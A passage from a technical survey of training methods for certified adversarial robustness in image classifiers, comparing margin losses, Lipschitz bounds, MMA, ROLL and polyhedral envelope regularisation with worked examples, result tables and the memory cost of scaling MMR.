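They tested the networks with the sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and with a version that repeats it in small steps. For MNIST, they created adversarial examples on a separate network trained with cross-entropy. At an $l_\infty$ size of 0.1, the best network trained with the margin loss classified 90% of these examples correctly, and a cross-entropy network classified 67%. On ImageNet, under a single-step attack of the same size with full access to the network, accuracy was 44% with the margin loss and 33% without it. Single-step attacks and attacks created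 on another network are weak tests, so the true robust accuracy could be much lower.

Robustness was only one aim of the loss. When Elsayed and colleagues replaced 80% of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, the network trained with the $l_2$ version still reached 96.4% test accuracy, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy.

### Penalising the slope

The Cross-Lipschitz regulariser of Hein and Andriushchenko penalises only the denominator of the ratio. With $K$ classes, it averages the following penalty over the training points:

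$$\Omega(x)=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{r}\sum_{s\neq r}\big\|\nabla f_r(x)-\nabla f_s(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Cross-entropy falls as the score gap grows, so minimising it favours a larger numerator. In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, the score gap at $x=(1,1)$ has slope $(-1,7)$, so $\Omega=2\times50/4=25$. Doubling both scores lowers the cross-entropy without moving any boundary, but it also raises $\Omega$ from 25 to 100. The regulariser therefore discourages reducing the loss by rescaling alone. Adding the same function to every score changes neither term, which is sensible because the predictions don't change either.

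A small slope at the training points guarantees nothing by itself. The guarantee comes from the theorem by Hein and Andriushchenko given earlier, which needs the steepest slope in a ball of radius $R$ around $x$. For one hidden layer with weight vectors $u_r$ and output weights $w_{jr}$, the squared slope of the gap between classes $c$ and $s$ at a point $z$ is

$$\sum_{r,m}\beta_{rm}\,\sigma'(\langle u_r,z\rangle)\,\sigma'(\langle u_m,z\rangle),\qquad \beta_{rm}=(w_{cr}-w_{sr})(w_{cm}-w_{sm})\langle u_r,u_m\rangle .$$

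Within the ball, the input of unit $r$ can change by at most $R\|u_r\|_2$. The derivative $\sigma'$ never decreases as its input grows, so it is smallest and largest at the two ends of this range. Using the largest value where $\beta_{rm}$ is positive and the smallest where it is negative gives an upper bound on the slope. A binary search then finds the best $R$. Hein and Andriushchenko used the softplus function $\frac1\alpha\log(1+e^{\alpha t})$, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, because their theorem assumes continuous derivatives.

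The same bound works for ReLUs, whose derivative is 0 or 1, and it can certify a larger radius than the region certificate, as the two-unit network shows. The two weight vectors are orthogonal, so the mixed terms vanish and the slope is at most $\sqrt{25+25}=7.07$ however large the ball is. With 4 added to score A, the score gap is 6 and the certified radius is $6/7.07=0.849$, which is the exact radius. The region certificate stops at 0.6, where the second unit switches off. The slope bound still holds beyond this boundary because it also covers the slope with that unit off.

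### Cross-Lipschitz and MMR on the same architecture

Croce and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on MNIST, using the Cross-Lipschitz regulariser, and reported the one with the best certified error. They certified it with the KW verifier, which gives tighter bounds than the original guarantee. The table compares it with their other networks of the same architecture, for $l_2$ perturbations of size 0.3. All figures are percentages.

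| Training | Clean error | Attack error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 1.73 | 9.7 | 66.3 |
| AT | 1.15 | 2.6 | 16.9 |
| MMR | 2.40 | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.38 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| MMR+AT | 1.77 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| KW | 1.19 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

The Cross-Lipschitz network has a higher certified error than MMR+AT but a lower one than MMR without adversarial training. Its clean and attack errors are lower than those of both MMR networks. Its robust test error lies between 2.5% and 7.2%, and that of MMR+AT between 3.8% and 6.4%, so either of these two networks could be more robust.

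Cross-Lipschitz regularisation complicates the case for the region term, because its certified error is less than half that of adversarial training even though it has no such term and uses no adversarial examples. Small slopes also seem to make certification easier in a network with one hidden layer. Croce and colleagues report the comparison only for this dataset and architecture, so it does not show whether the same holds in deeper networks.

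### Widening the score gap

A recent method works mainly on the numerator. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, adds two terms to the cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{CE}+0.1\,\max\big(0,\,1-m(x)\big)^2+0.5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big),\qquad m(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{s\neq y}f_s(x).$$

The first term penalises score gaps below 1. The second uses the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ to measure how far the predicted class probabilities $p$ for the image are from those for a noisy and blurred copy $\tilde x$, so it penalises predictions that shift under these mild changes.

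Khazem justifies the method with a theorem that guarantees a radius of $\min\{r,\ m(x)/M\}$, where $M$ bounds the slope of the score gaps within distance $r$ of $x$. This is essentially Hein and Andriushchenko's earlier guarantee. But the training doesn't compute $M$, and Khazem acknowledges that predictions can be stable under random noise even when the worst-case slope is large. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that random and adversarial perturbations can have very different effects.

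The first term also isn't a distance, because a network can meet the threshold of 1 by scaling up its scores. In the two-unit network, the score gap is 2, so the penalty is zero even though the robustness radius is only 0.283.

In tests with ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, the method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.6% to 91.1% on clean images and from 39.9% to 43.5% on artificially corrupted ones, averaged over three training runs. It also made the network's confidence match its accuracy better. The corruptions partly resemble the noise and blur used in training. These tests cover ordinary image degradation, so they can't replace a test with attacks designed to change the predicted class.

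### Training at the shortest successful perturbation

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, take the robustness radius itself as the margin. For a correctly classified image, write $d(x)$ for this radius and $\delta^*$ for the perturbation that attains it. Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training aims to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\max\big(0,\ d_{\max}-d(x_i)\big)+\beta\sum_{\text{misclassified}}\mathrm{CE}(f(x_j),y_j).$$

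Increasing $d(x)$ directly is difficult because it is the result of a search, and the decision boundary moves whenever the weights change. Ding and colleagues proved that a suitable gradient step that lowers the classification loss at $x+\delta^*$, the nearest point on the decision boundary, increases $d(x)$, so the search doesn't have to be differentiated. When the true class scores higher at that point, the boundary has moved past it.

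For MMR, the gradient of a distance also depends on the nearest boundary point $z^*$. With two classes and the $l_2$ norm, MMR and MMA push the weights in the same direction if the shortest perturbation stays inside $Q(x)$. They differ when it leaves $Q(x)$, because MMR still uses the affine function from $Q(x)$ while MMA evaluates the actual network.

In practice, an attack estimates $\delta^*$ for each image.

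1. PGD searches for an adversarial perturbation within a limit $\epsilon_i$, which the method stores separately for every training image.
2. A bisection search along the direction PGD found locates the point where the class changes.
3. The length of this shorter or longer perturbation becomes the new $\epsilon_i$. If it is below $d_{\max}$, the perturbed image goes into the training batch.

The attack may miss the shortest perturbation, so $\epsilon_i$ is only an upper estimate of the robustness radius and not a certificate. Training on boundary points alone also made the loss so flat around the images that PGD became less effective. Ding and colleagues fixed this by giving the clean images a third of the weight in the loss.

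Their second theoretical result explains why a fixed $\epsilon$ can be a poor choice. Adversarial training raises a lower bound on an image's margin if $\epsilon$ is below that margin. If $\epsilon$ is above it, training only raises an upper bound, and the margin may shrink. To test this, Ding and colleagues tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images and estimated their $l_2$ margins with a strong attack. After adversarial training at $\epsilon=2.5$, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA with $d_{\max}=3$. Adversarial training had enlarged margins that were already wide but did little for the difficult images.

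The main experiment used CIFAR-10 with $l_\infty$ perturbations. An image counted as robust only if it survived all 320 PGD attacks, some run on the network itself and others transferred from 31 other networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that has separate loss terms for accuracy and robustness.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
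|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, $\epsilon=8/255$ | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 0.2 |
| AT, $\epsilon=16/255$ | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 1.5 |
| AT, $\epsilon=24/255$ | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}=32/255$ | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.2 | 0.7 |

MMA is much less sensitive to its threshold than adversarial training is to $\epsilon$. Adversarial training fails at $\epsilon = 24/255$, with about 10% accuracy on ten classes, but MMA still trains well with a threshold of 32/255. Raising $\epsilon$ gradually from zero also prevents the failure, as the theory predicts, though clean accuracy is only 58.4%.

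MMA's advantage in robustness is small. Against perturbations of size 8/255, its accuracy is less than a percentage point higher than that of adversarial training with perturbations of the same size, and almost six points lower than that of TRADES, which has about the same clean accuracy as MMA. MMA overtakes TRADES only at larger perturbations, where both networks misclassify most images.

All of these figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Ding and colleagues also ran a gradient-free attack on the first 100 test images for each of their $l_\infty$ MMA networks, and it never succeeded on an image where PGD had failed. This makes it less likely that PGD failed merely because the networks' gradients were uninformative, but 100 images are a limited test.

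Ding and colleagues object that MMR works only for ReLU networks and had improved robustness only to small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, attacks of size 2/255 raise the error of the convolutional MMR+AT network to 47.9%, while the MMA network has an error of 52.8% under perturbations four times as large (8/255). This isn't a controlled comparison because the architectures differ. MMR+AT can also certify part of its robustness, which MMA cannot do.

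### Enlarging regions to stabilise gradients

*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) enlarges linear regions for a different purpose, which is to make gradient-based explanations more stable. Researchers often use the gradient of a prediction's score to indicate how much each pixel matters, but in ordinary networks a slight change to the image can change the gradient greatly. The gradient is constant within a linear region, so the margin in this paper is the $l_2$ region distance $d_B$. Lee and colleagues derived the same formula for $d_B$ as Croce and colleagues at about the same time.

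They found that $d_B$ itself was hard to optimise, because it is a minimum of ratios. Their loss, ROLL (for "robust local linearity"), separates the two parts of each ratio. If unit $i$ has input $h_i$ at $x$ and there are $N$ hidden units, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\|\nabla h_i\|_2^2+C\max\big(0,\,1-|h_i|\big)\Big].$$

The first term keeps each unit's slope small, and the second pushes the unit's input at least 1 away from zero. When the second term is zero, the region boundary set by unit $i$ is at least $1/\|\nabla h_i\|_2$ from the data point. Support vector machines also treat the numerator and denominator of this distance separately to find the widest gap between two classes. One version of ROLL includes only the units with the largest penalties, but the best networks were trained with all units penalised.

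In the two-unit network, both slopes have length 5 and both inputs exceed 1, so ROLL's average penalty is 25 before multiplying by $\lambda$. Dividing the hidden weights and offsets by 3 lowers this penalty to 2.8 without moving any boundary, whereas it would not lower MMR's penalty. Once rescaling has brought the smallest input down to about 1, the boundaries must move for ROLL's penalty to fall further.

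Lee and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST with a fully connected network of four layers.

| Training | Accuracy | Median $d_B$ ($l_2$) | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, $C=0.25$ | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, $C=1$ | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

ROLL made the median region distance about 15 times as large at the same accuracy, and about 50 times as large with accuracy one percentage point lower. The distances are still short compared with those of the MMR network with one hidden layer, though the two networks differ in depth. The MMR network had a mean certified radius of 0.22 on MNIST, so its mean region distance must be at least 0.22.

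The loss uses no class labels, and the guarantee covers the gradient rather than the prediction. In the network with 97% accuracy, some similar-looking digits, such as a 1 and a 7, share a region. A decision boundary can run through a large region, so MMR also needs its decision term.

Lee and colleagues also reduce the computation needed to find the slope of every hidden unit. Backpropagation needs a separate pass for each unit. They instead fix the on/off pattern, which makes the network affine, and run one input per pixel through it. Subtracting the result for an all-zero input from each of these results gives the slopes of all units with respect to that pixel. For larger images, they pick a few pixels at random and scale up the result.

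Compared with a plain training step on MNIST, a step took 242 times as long with backpropagation, 21 times as long with the exact method and 2.3 times as long with three random pixels. The random version made training on 299 by 299 pixel colour images possible. MMR can't simply adopt it, because sampling pixels gives an unbiased estimate of a sum of squared slopes but a biased one when the slope is in a denominator.

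### Dividing by a global slope bound

If the slope bound holds everywhere, the certificate needs no ball and no linear region. Suppose that for some number $M$ the score vector satisfies $\|f(z)-f(x)\|_p\le M\|z-x\|_p$ for all inputs. The smallest such $M$ is the network's Lipschitz constant. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation $\delta$ can then change the gap between two scores by at most $2^{1/q}M\|\delta\|_p$, so the prediction is safe up to a radius of

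$$\frac{f_c(x)-\max_{s\neq c}f_s(x)}{2^{1/q}\,M}.$$

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents this type of guarantee for a general $l_p$ norm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) emphasises that certifying an image takes a single forward pass once $M$ is known. The certificate works with any activation function that has a bounded slope, including sigmoid and tanh, which MMR excludes.

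Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama introduced in 2018, builds the certificate into the loss. To reach a target radius $r$ in $l_2$, it adds $\sqrt2\,M r$ to the score of every rival class before computing the cross-entropy. In the two-unit network $M=5$, so a target of 0.3 raises class B's score by 2.12, from 3 to 5.12, just above class A's score of 5. The cross-entropy rises from 0.13 to 0.76 because the actual radius, 0.283, is below the target. Gradient descent can lower this loss by widening the score gap or by reducing $M$.

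The usual way to bound $M$ is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. In $l_2$, a weight matrix's constant is its largest singular value, and the ReLU's is 1. The hidden weights $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$ are orthogonal and have length 5, so the matrix stretches every vector by a factor of 5. The bound on the slope of the score gap is $5\sqrt2=7.07$, and the slope at $x$ equals this bound. With 4 added to score A, the certified radius is $6/7.07=0.849$. This is again the exact radius, while the region certificate gives only 0.6.

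The result depends on the weights being orthogonal. If both units had weights $(3,4)$, the largest singular value would rise to 7.07 and the slope bound to 10. But the two contributions would cancel whenever both units are on, so the true slope would never exceed 5 and the certified radius would be too small by a factor of two. These errors multiply in a deep network, so if each of ten layers added a factor of two, the certified radius would shrink by a factor of about a thousand. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes the product of the layer bounds as typically far too pessimistic for networks trained without constraints on their layers.

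Hein and Andriushchenko compared the radius from a global bound with the radius from their local bound for networks with one hidden layer. Without a regulariser, the global radius averaged 69% of the local radius on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the CIFAR-10 figure was 13%. The Cross-Lipschitz regulariser reduced the MNIST figure to 21%, presumably because it flattens the scores around the training images but allows them to be steep elsewhere. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large areas with sharp transitions between them, and that a global constant reflects only the transitions.

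### Networks with a slope of at most one

The alternative is to design the network so that the bound is tight. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the product of the layer constants is at most 1. The certified $l_2$ radius is then the score gap divided by $\sqrt2$.

Ding and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a global constraint is often so strong that it harms accuracy. In principle it needn't, because any two-class classifier can be replaced by the signed distance from each input to the decision boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. This function gives the same predictions, its slope never exceeds 1, and its absolute value is the exact robustness radius. In practice, it is difficult to train a network that comes close to such a function.

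Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report the best clean and certified accuracy so far for 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They also trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, where certified accuracy at an $l_2$ radius of 1 improved by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this radius guarantees an $l_\infty$ radius of only about 0.7/255, so the result is not directly comparable with the $l_\infty$ experiments on smaller images.

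Every part of the architecture preserves distances or shrinks them slightly. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, and training updates them within the set of orthogonal matrices, so no penalty or correction is needed to keep them orthogonal. To combine information from different parts of an image, the architecture shifts values to neighbouring positions instead of using convolutions, and these shifts do not increase the norm.

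The activation is based on the absolute value, whose slope has magnitude 1 on both sides of zero, whereas a ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. The absolute value is piecewise linear, but the network also pools values by their $l_2$ norm, which is not, so MMR's region distance doesn't apply to the network.

Accuracy depends on how the individual layers are built. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) compares several designs statistically. Sandwich layers had the best average rank for clean accuracy (2.02) and were significantly better than all five alternatives. One of the two new LDLT layers came second (2.72), ahead of orthogonal layers (3.42).

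1-Lipschitz networks have been used at a larger scale than any MMR experiment. An MMR penalty requires the distance to the boundary of every hidden unit, while a 1-Lipschitz network requires only its class scores. But the network must use special layers, so the approach can certify an ordinary trained network only with the loose product bound.

### The defences side by side

| Defence | Margin measured | Guarantee | Activations supported | Cost per training step |
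|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR | region distance and decision distance | class, up to the smaller distance | piecewise linear | affine coefficients of every hidden unit |
| Large-margin loss | linearised distance to rival classes, at any layer | none | any with usable gradients | 1.2 to 1.6 times plain training |
| Cross-Lipschitz | slope of the score gaps at training points | class, with a separate local slope bound (computed for one hidden layer) | any with usable gradients; softplus for the original guarantee | input gradients of all class scores |
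| Score gap with consistency (Khazem) | score gap and stability under noise | none in practice | any | one extra forward pass on a perturbed copy |
| MMA | length of the shortest perturbation an attack finds | none | any with usable gradients | a PGD attack and a bisection search per image |
| ROLL | $l_2$ region distance | gradient only, not class | piecewise linear | 2.3 times plain training with three sampled pixels, 21 times without sampling |
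| Lipschitz-margin and 1-Lipschitz training | score gap divided by a global slope bound | class, after one forward pass | any with a known slope bound | bounding the layer constants or keeping the weights orthogonal |

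## Can a relaxed linear bound replace the linear region?

Croce and colleagues knew when they proposed MMR that KW's bounds were tighter than their own, but they built the regulariser on the region certificate because it has a clear geometrical meaning and training can maximise it directly. Liu and colleagues considered the region bounds trivial in practice. Like MMR, their method measures distances to hyperplanes, but it derives the hyperplanes from a relaxed bound of the kind KW uses instead of from the linear region. Their training term, polyhedral envelope regularisation (PER), is the closest successor to MMR.

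### From the region to the envelope

The region certificate uses the exact affine function at $x$, so it cannot extend beyond the region where that function is exact. PER fixes a ball first and then computes affine functions that are valid throughout it.

1. Choose a budget $\epsilon$, the radius of a ball around $x$ in the $l_p$ norm.
2. For each rival class $s$, compute an affine function that never exceeds the score gap anywhere in the ball:

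$$f_c(z)-f_s(z)\ \ge\ \langle u_s,z\rangle+t_s\qquad\text{whenever}\quad \|z-x\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

3. Measure the distance from $x$ to the hyperplane on which this function is zero:

$$d_s=\frac{\langle u_s,x\rangle+t_s}{\|u_s\|_q}.$$

If all these functions are positive at $x$, the certified radius is

$$\min\big\{\epsilon,\ \min_{s\neq c}d_s\big\}.$$

Any point $z$ closer to $x$ than this radius lies in the ball, where the affine functions are valid, and on the positive side of every hyperplane, so class $c$ still has the highest score at $z$. If any of the functions is zero or negative at $x$, the method certifies nothing, even though the network may be robust.

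The polyhedral envelope is the set of points where none of the affine functions is negative. It has at most one side per rival class, so at most nine for MNIST, whereas the linear region of the network with 1,024 hidden units can have a side for every unit.

The formula doesn't include region boundaries because the affine functions remain valid when a ReLU in the ball switches. The budget $\epsilon$ replaces $d_B$ as the limit beyond which the bound gives no guarantee, but the user can choose $\epsilon$, whereas $d_B$ depends on the weights. Setting $\epsilon=d_B(x)$ recovers the two-case theorem, since no ReLU switches inside that ball, the KW-style bounds are exact, and $\min_s d_s$ equals the decision distance.

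### Computing the affine bounds

The bounds come from replacing each activation function by two straight lines, one below it and one above. Suppose the input $h$ of a ReLU ranges from $l$ to $u$ within the ball. A stable ReLU needs no approximation. If $l<0<u$, the verifier Fast-Lin, which gives the same certificates as KW, uses two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,h\ \le\ \sigma(h)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(h-l).$$

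A lower bound on a score gap uses the lower line for units that contribute positively to the gap and the upper line for units that contribute negatively. The remaining operations are affine, so they combine into a single affine function of the earlier layer's values. Repeating the substitution back to the input gives $u_s$ and $t_s$.

This procedure does not require a piecewise-linear activation function. A sigmoid has no linear region, but on any bounded range it lies between two parallel lines. On the range from $-2$ to 2, for example, it stays within 0.041 of the line $0.5+0.19h$, which joins its values at the two ends. Tanh can be bounded in the same way, so PER can certify and train networks to which MMR does not apply.

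The lines must be further apart when the input range is wider. For inputs from $-4$ to 4, the sigmoid differs by up to 0.141 from the line joining its end values, more than three times as much as on the narrower range. A larger $\epsilon$ widens the range of every unit and, in a ReLU network, makes more units unstable. Errors from early layers also widen the ranges in later ones. As $\epsilon$ grows, the hyperplanes therefore move inwards while the limit set by the ball moves outwards.

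### Choosing the budget

The two-unit network from the earlier sections shows both effects. With 4 added to score A, the score gap at $x=(1,1)$ is 6, the region certificate proves an $l_2$ radius of 0.6, and the true radius is 0.849. The units' inputs are 5 and 3, and a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change each by up to $5\epsilon$.

At $\epsilon=0.8$, the first unit stays on. The second ranges from $-1$ to 7, so its upper line is $0.875(h_2+1)$. At $x$ this line equals 3.5, which is 0.5 above the true output, so the bound on the score gap is 5.5. The bound's slope is $(-0.5,\,6.625)$, of length 6.64, and the hyperplane is $5.5/6.64=0.828$ away. This is outside the ball, so the certified radius is the ball's radius, 0.8. The table repeats the calculation for other budgets.

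| Budget $\epsilon$ | Unstable ReLUs | Bound on the score gap at $x$ | Distance to the hyperplane | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 6.00 | 0.849 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | one | 5.50 | 0.828 | 0.800 |
| 1.0 | one | 5.00 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| 1.5 | both | 2.92 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| 2.0 | both | 1.25 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 3.0 | both | −1.67 | – | none |

The best budget is about 0.823, where the two limits meet. The certificate then proves 97% of the true radius, compared with 71% for the region certificate. Too large a budget gives a worse result than the region certificate, as in the rows from 1.5 onwards. Every row gives a valid certificate, so one can try several budgets and keep the largest radius.

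The row for $\epsilon=1$ illustrates what Liu and colleagues mean by "more fine-grained" certified robustness. A verifier that tests only whether the whole ball is safe certifies nothing at this size, because the true radius is below 1. The envelope uses the same affine function to certify a radius of 0.781.

At a fixed test size $\epsilon$ and without the pixel limits, the envelope certifies the full ball for the same images as a yes-or-no test based on the same bounds. This is because the smallest value of the affine function on the ball is $\langle u_s,x\rangle+t_s-\epsilon\|u_s\|_q$, which is at least zero exactly when $d_s\ge\epsilon$. The envelope also gives the distance $d_s$ itself, which is useful for measuring radii and, above all, for training, because gradient descent can increase it even for an image that fails the test.

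### The regulariser

For training, PER uses the true class $y$ in place of $c$ and keeps the sign of each distance, as MMR does. Write $\tilde d_1\le\tilde d_2\le\dots$ for the signed distances in increasing order. The penalty is

$$\mathrm{PER}(x)=\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{T}\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\tilde d_i}{\gamma}\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the threshold, $\lambda$ the weight and $T$ the number of nearest hyperplanes in the sum. The training loss is this penalty plus the usual cross-entropy. The formula has the same shape as MMR's decision term. As with MMR, doubling all the class scores leaves the penalty unchanged.

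Although no separate term pushes region boundaries away, the affine bounds have some of the same effect. An unstable ReLU loosens the bound, which lowers $\tilde d_i$. Training can then reduce the penalty either by making the ReLU stable or by leaving it unstable and widening the score gap. MMR, by contrast, penalises a nearby region boundary whether or not crossing it helps an attacker.

With $\gamma=1$ and a budget of 0.5, PER's penalty for the modified two-unit network is $0.151\lambda$, the same as MMR's decision term when $\lambda=1$. MMR with both thresholds at 1 adds a region penalty of 0.4 for the boundary at distance 0.6. That boundary doesn't affect PER's penalty because it lies outside the ball.

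PER also handles the one-input classifier with scores 1 and $3\,\sigma(z-0.5)$, on which MMR's decision term fails at $z=0$. With a budget of 1, the unit's input ranges from $-1.5$ to 0.5 and the bound on the score gap is $0.25-0.75z$. This bound reaches zero at $z=0.33$, which is within the budget, so the penalty is positive and its gradient changes the inactive unit's weights. With a budget of 0.8, PER certifies a radius of 0.8, compared with 0.5 from the region certificate.

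KW training optimises similar bounds but puts the worst-case score gaps into the cross-entropy, which never reaches zero. For the modified network at $\epsilon=0.5$, the smallest possible score gap is 2.46 and the loss is still 0.08, so training keeps trying to widen the gap for an image that is already certified. PER's hinge is zero once every distance in the sum reaches the threshold. The image then contributes only its ordinary classification loss, so the regulariser interferes less with accuracy.

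The variant PER+AT adds adversarial examples to the training, as MMR+AT does.

Substituting the bounds back through the layers for every image takes the most computation. To reduce this, Liu and colleagues compute the penalty for only a random part of each batch and the classification loss for the whole batch. This subsampling gives an unbiased estimate of the average penalty but makes each update noisier.

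### The retest on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Liu and colleagues compared PER with the published MMR and KW networks. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for $l_\infty$ perturbations of size 2/255. The MIP verifier computed the certified error. The two versions of PER+AT differ in how they compute the affine bounds.

| Training | Clean error (%) | Certified error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMR | 34.6 | 61.0 |
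| MMR+AT | 35.4 | 54.2 |
| KW | 39.3 | 48.0 |
| PER+AT, first version | 28.9 | 48.4 |
| PER+AT, second version | 26.7 | 47.9 |

Both versions of PER+AT have a certified error about six percentage points lower than MMR+AT's, and their clean errors are 6.5 and 8.7 points lower. They match KW's certified error, and their clean errors are more than ten points lower than KW's. The comparison is reasonably fair to MMR because Croce and colleagues had chosen its settings by grid search for this dataset and architecture.

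The certified errors of the three older networks are identical to those Croce and colleagues reported for the first 1,000 test images, so they may be the original figures rather than an independent measurement. This does not weaken the comparison if the PER figures refer to the same images, but the retest may not count as a replication of the MMR results.

Assuming again that the test images are the same, the attack errors from the original experiments prove that PER+AT is more robust than the adversarially trained network. Attacks broke that network on 52.5% of the images, while PER+AT has a certified error of at most 48.4%. The second version achieves this with about the same clean error as the adversarially trained network (26.7% against 27.0%). MMR+AT had an attack error of 47.9%, equal to the second version's certified error, so the newer network is at least as robust as MMR+AT but not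 provably more robust. It is clearly more accurate, and a verifier can certify a larger share of images for it.

PER+AT also does better than the control network of Xiao and colleagues, which used adversarial training with simple pruning and had practically the same errors as MMR+AT. So on CIFAR-10 the relaxed bound, unlike the linear region, improves on simple pruning.

The improvement is clearest on MNIST with one hidden layer and $l_\infty$ perturbations of size 0.1. The best PER network has a certified error of 7.7%, compared with 14.1% for MMR+AT. Croce and colleagues found adversarial examples for 14.0% of the images on the MMR+AT network and 10.9% on the KW network. If the evaluations used the same test images, the PER network is provably more robust than both.

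Training based on interval arithmetic did better than PER on MNIST at $\epsilon=0.3$ and 0.4, where the linear bounds are looser. PER did better than the interval-based baselines on CIFAR-10, but those baselines used the same subsampling as PER, which weakened them, so this lead is not good evidence that PER is the better method.

### Centring a point in its region

*Provable Robustness by Geometric Regularization of ReLU Networks* takes the opposite course from PER and keeps the exact linear region. Instead of measuring the distance to the nearest boundary, its regulariser pulls each training point towards the analytic centre of its polytope. If the polytope consists of the points with $\langle a_i,z\rangle+b_i\ge0$ for all $i$, its analytic centre is the point that maximises

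$$\sum_i\log\big(\langle a_i,z\rangle+b_i\big).$$

The logarithm falls without limit as a point approaches any boundary, so the centre lies well inside. Barrier methods in optimisation use the same function to keep solutions away from constraints.

All the boundaries influence the centre, and the nearest influence it most. In the two-unit network, the region boundaries are at $l_2$ distances of 0.6 and 1 from $x$, and they push on $x$ with relative strengths of $1/0.6$ and $1/1$. The original MMR uses only the boundary at 0.6. The version with several hyperplanes uses the $k_B$ nearest boundaries, each only while its distance is below the threshold.

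Being central is also different from being far from the boundary. In one dimension, a point 0.01 from both ends of its region is at the centre, but its region distance is only 0.01. A point 0.5 from one end and 2 from the other is off centre, but its region distance is 0.5, fifty times as large. MMR's region term measures the region distance, which limits the certificate, while position relative to the centre depends on the region's shape but not its size.

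The analytic centre depends on the hidden units that define the region, as well as on its shape. For the interval from 0 to 1, with one hidden unit switching at each end, the centre is at 0.5. Adding a duplicate of the unit that switches at 0 moves the centre to 0.67, although the region and all its distances stay the same. An unbounded region may have no analytic centre. For example, the two-unit network's region around $x$ is an infinite wedge in which the sum of logarithms grows without limit, so a centre exists only once the pixel limits bound the region.

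Like MMR's region term, centring ignores the class scores, so training a robust classifier also requires a way to keep the decision boundary away from the training points.

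## Does the approach scale to larger networks and perturbations?

MMR's penalty depends on the distance from each training image to the boundary of every hidden unit, and computing each distance requires the gradient of that unit's input with respect to the pixels. The small convolutional network on MNIST has 4,804 hidden units and 784 input pixels, so these gradients contain about 3.8 million numbers per image. The networks now common in certified training have almost fifty times as many units.

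### Memory and computation

Computing the slopes takes only one forward pass, so Croce and colleagues call the overhead small, but that pass involves far more work than an ordinary one. An ordinary pass multiplies each layer's weight matrix by a single vector. Computing the slopes requires multiplying it by the matrix $V^{(k-1)}$, which has one column per pixel. From the second layer on, this takes 784 times as many multiplications for an MNIST image.

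The first layer's slopes are its weights, so they need no extra computation. With one hidden layer of 1,024 units, that leaves only the slopes of the ten class scores, which take about ten times as many multiplications as the forward pass. The network with ten hidden layers has the same number of units, but its slopes take about 390 times as many multiplications as its forward pass. Training time grows less steeply because processors do much of this work in parallel. Lee and colleagues, who needed the same slopes to enlarge linear regions, measured training steps 21 times as long as plain ones on MNIST.

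The table shows the memory the slopes take up, assuming four bytes per number and the batch size of 128 that Croce and colleagues used. CNN7, a network with five convolutional and two dense layers, is the usual test case in recent work on certified training.

| Network | Hidden units | Inputs | Slope entries per image | Memory per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | 784 | 3.8 million | 1.9 GB |
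| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 6,244 | 3,072 | 19 million | 9.8 GB |
| CIFAR-10, CNN7 | 229,888 | 3,072 | 706 million | 362 GB |

Most of these entries are zero in a convolutional network, because a unit in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image. In CNN7, at most 47 million entries per image can be nonzero, so storing only those would reduce the batch to about 24 GB. Training needs more memory to differentiate the penalty, which the code released by Croce and colleagues builds as a TensorFlow computation graph. Penalising only the nearest 2% to 10% of the boundaries doesn't avoid the problem, because finding the nearest ones requires computing all the distances.

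### Why regions shrink as units are added

Each new hidden unit adds a boundary. The region distance is the minimum over all boundaries, so adding a unit cannot increase it if the other weights stay fixed. If the distances to $N$ boundaries were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and $D$, the smallest would average $D/(N+1)$, and using fifty times as many units would reduce the region distance to about a fiftieth of its previous value. The actual reduction may differ because real boundaries are not independent and training moves them.

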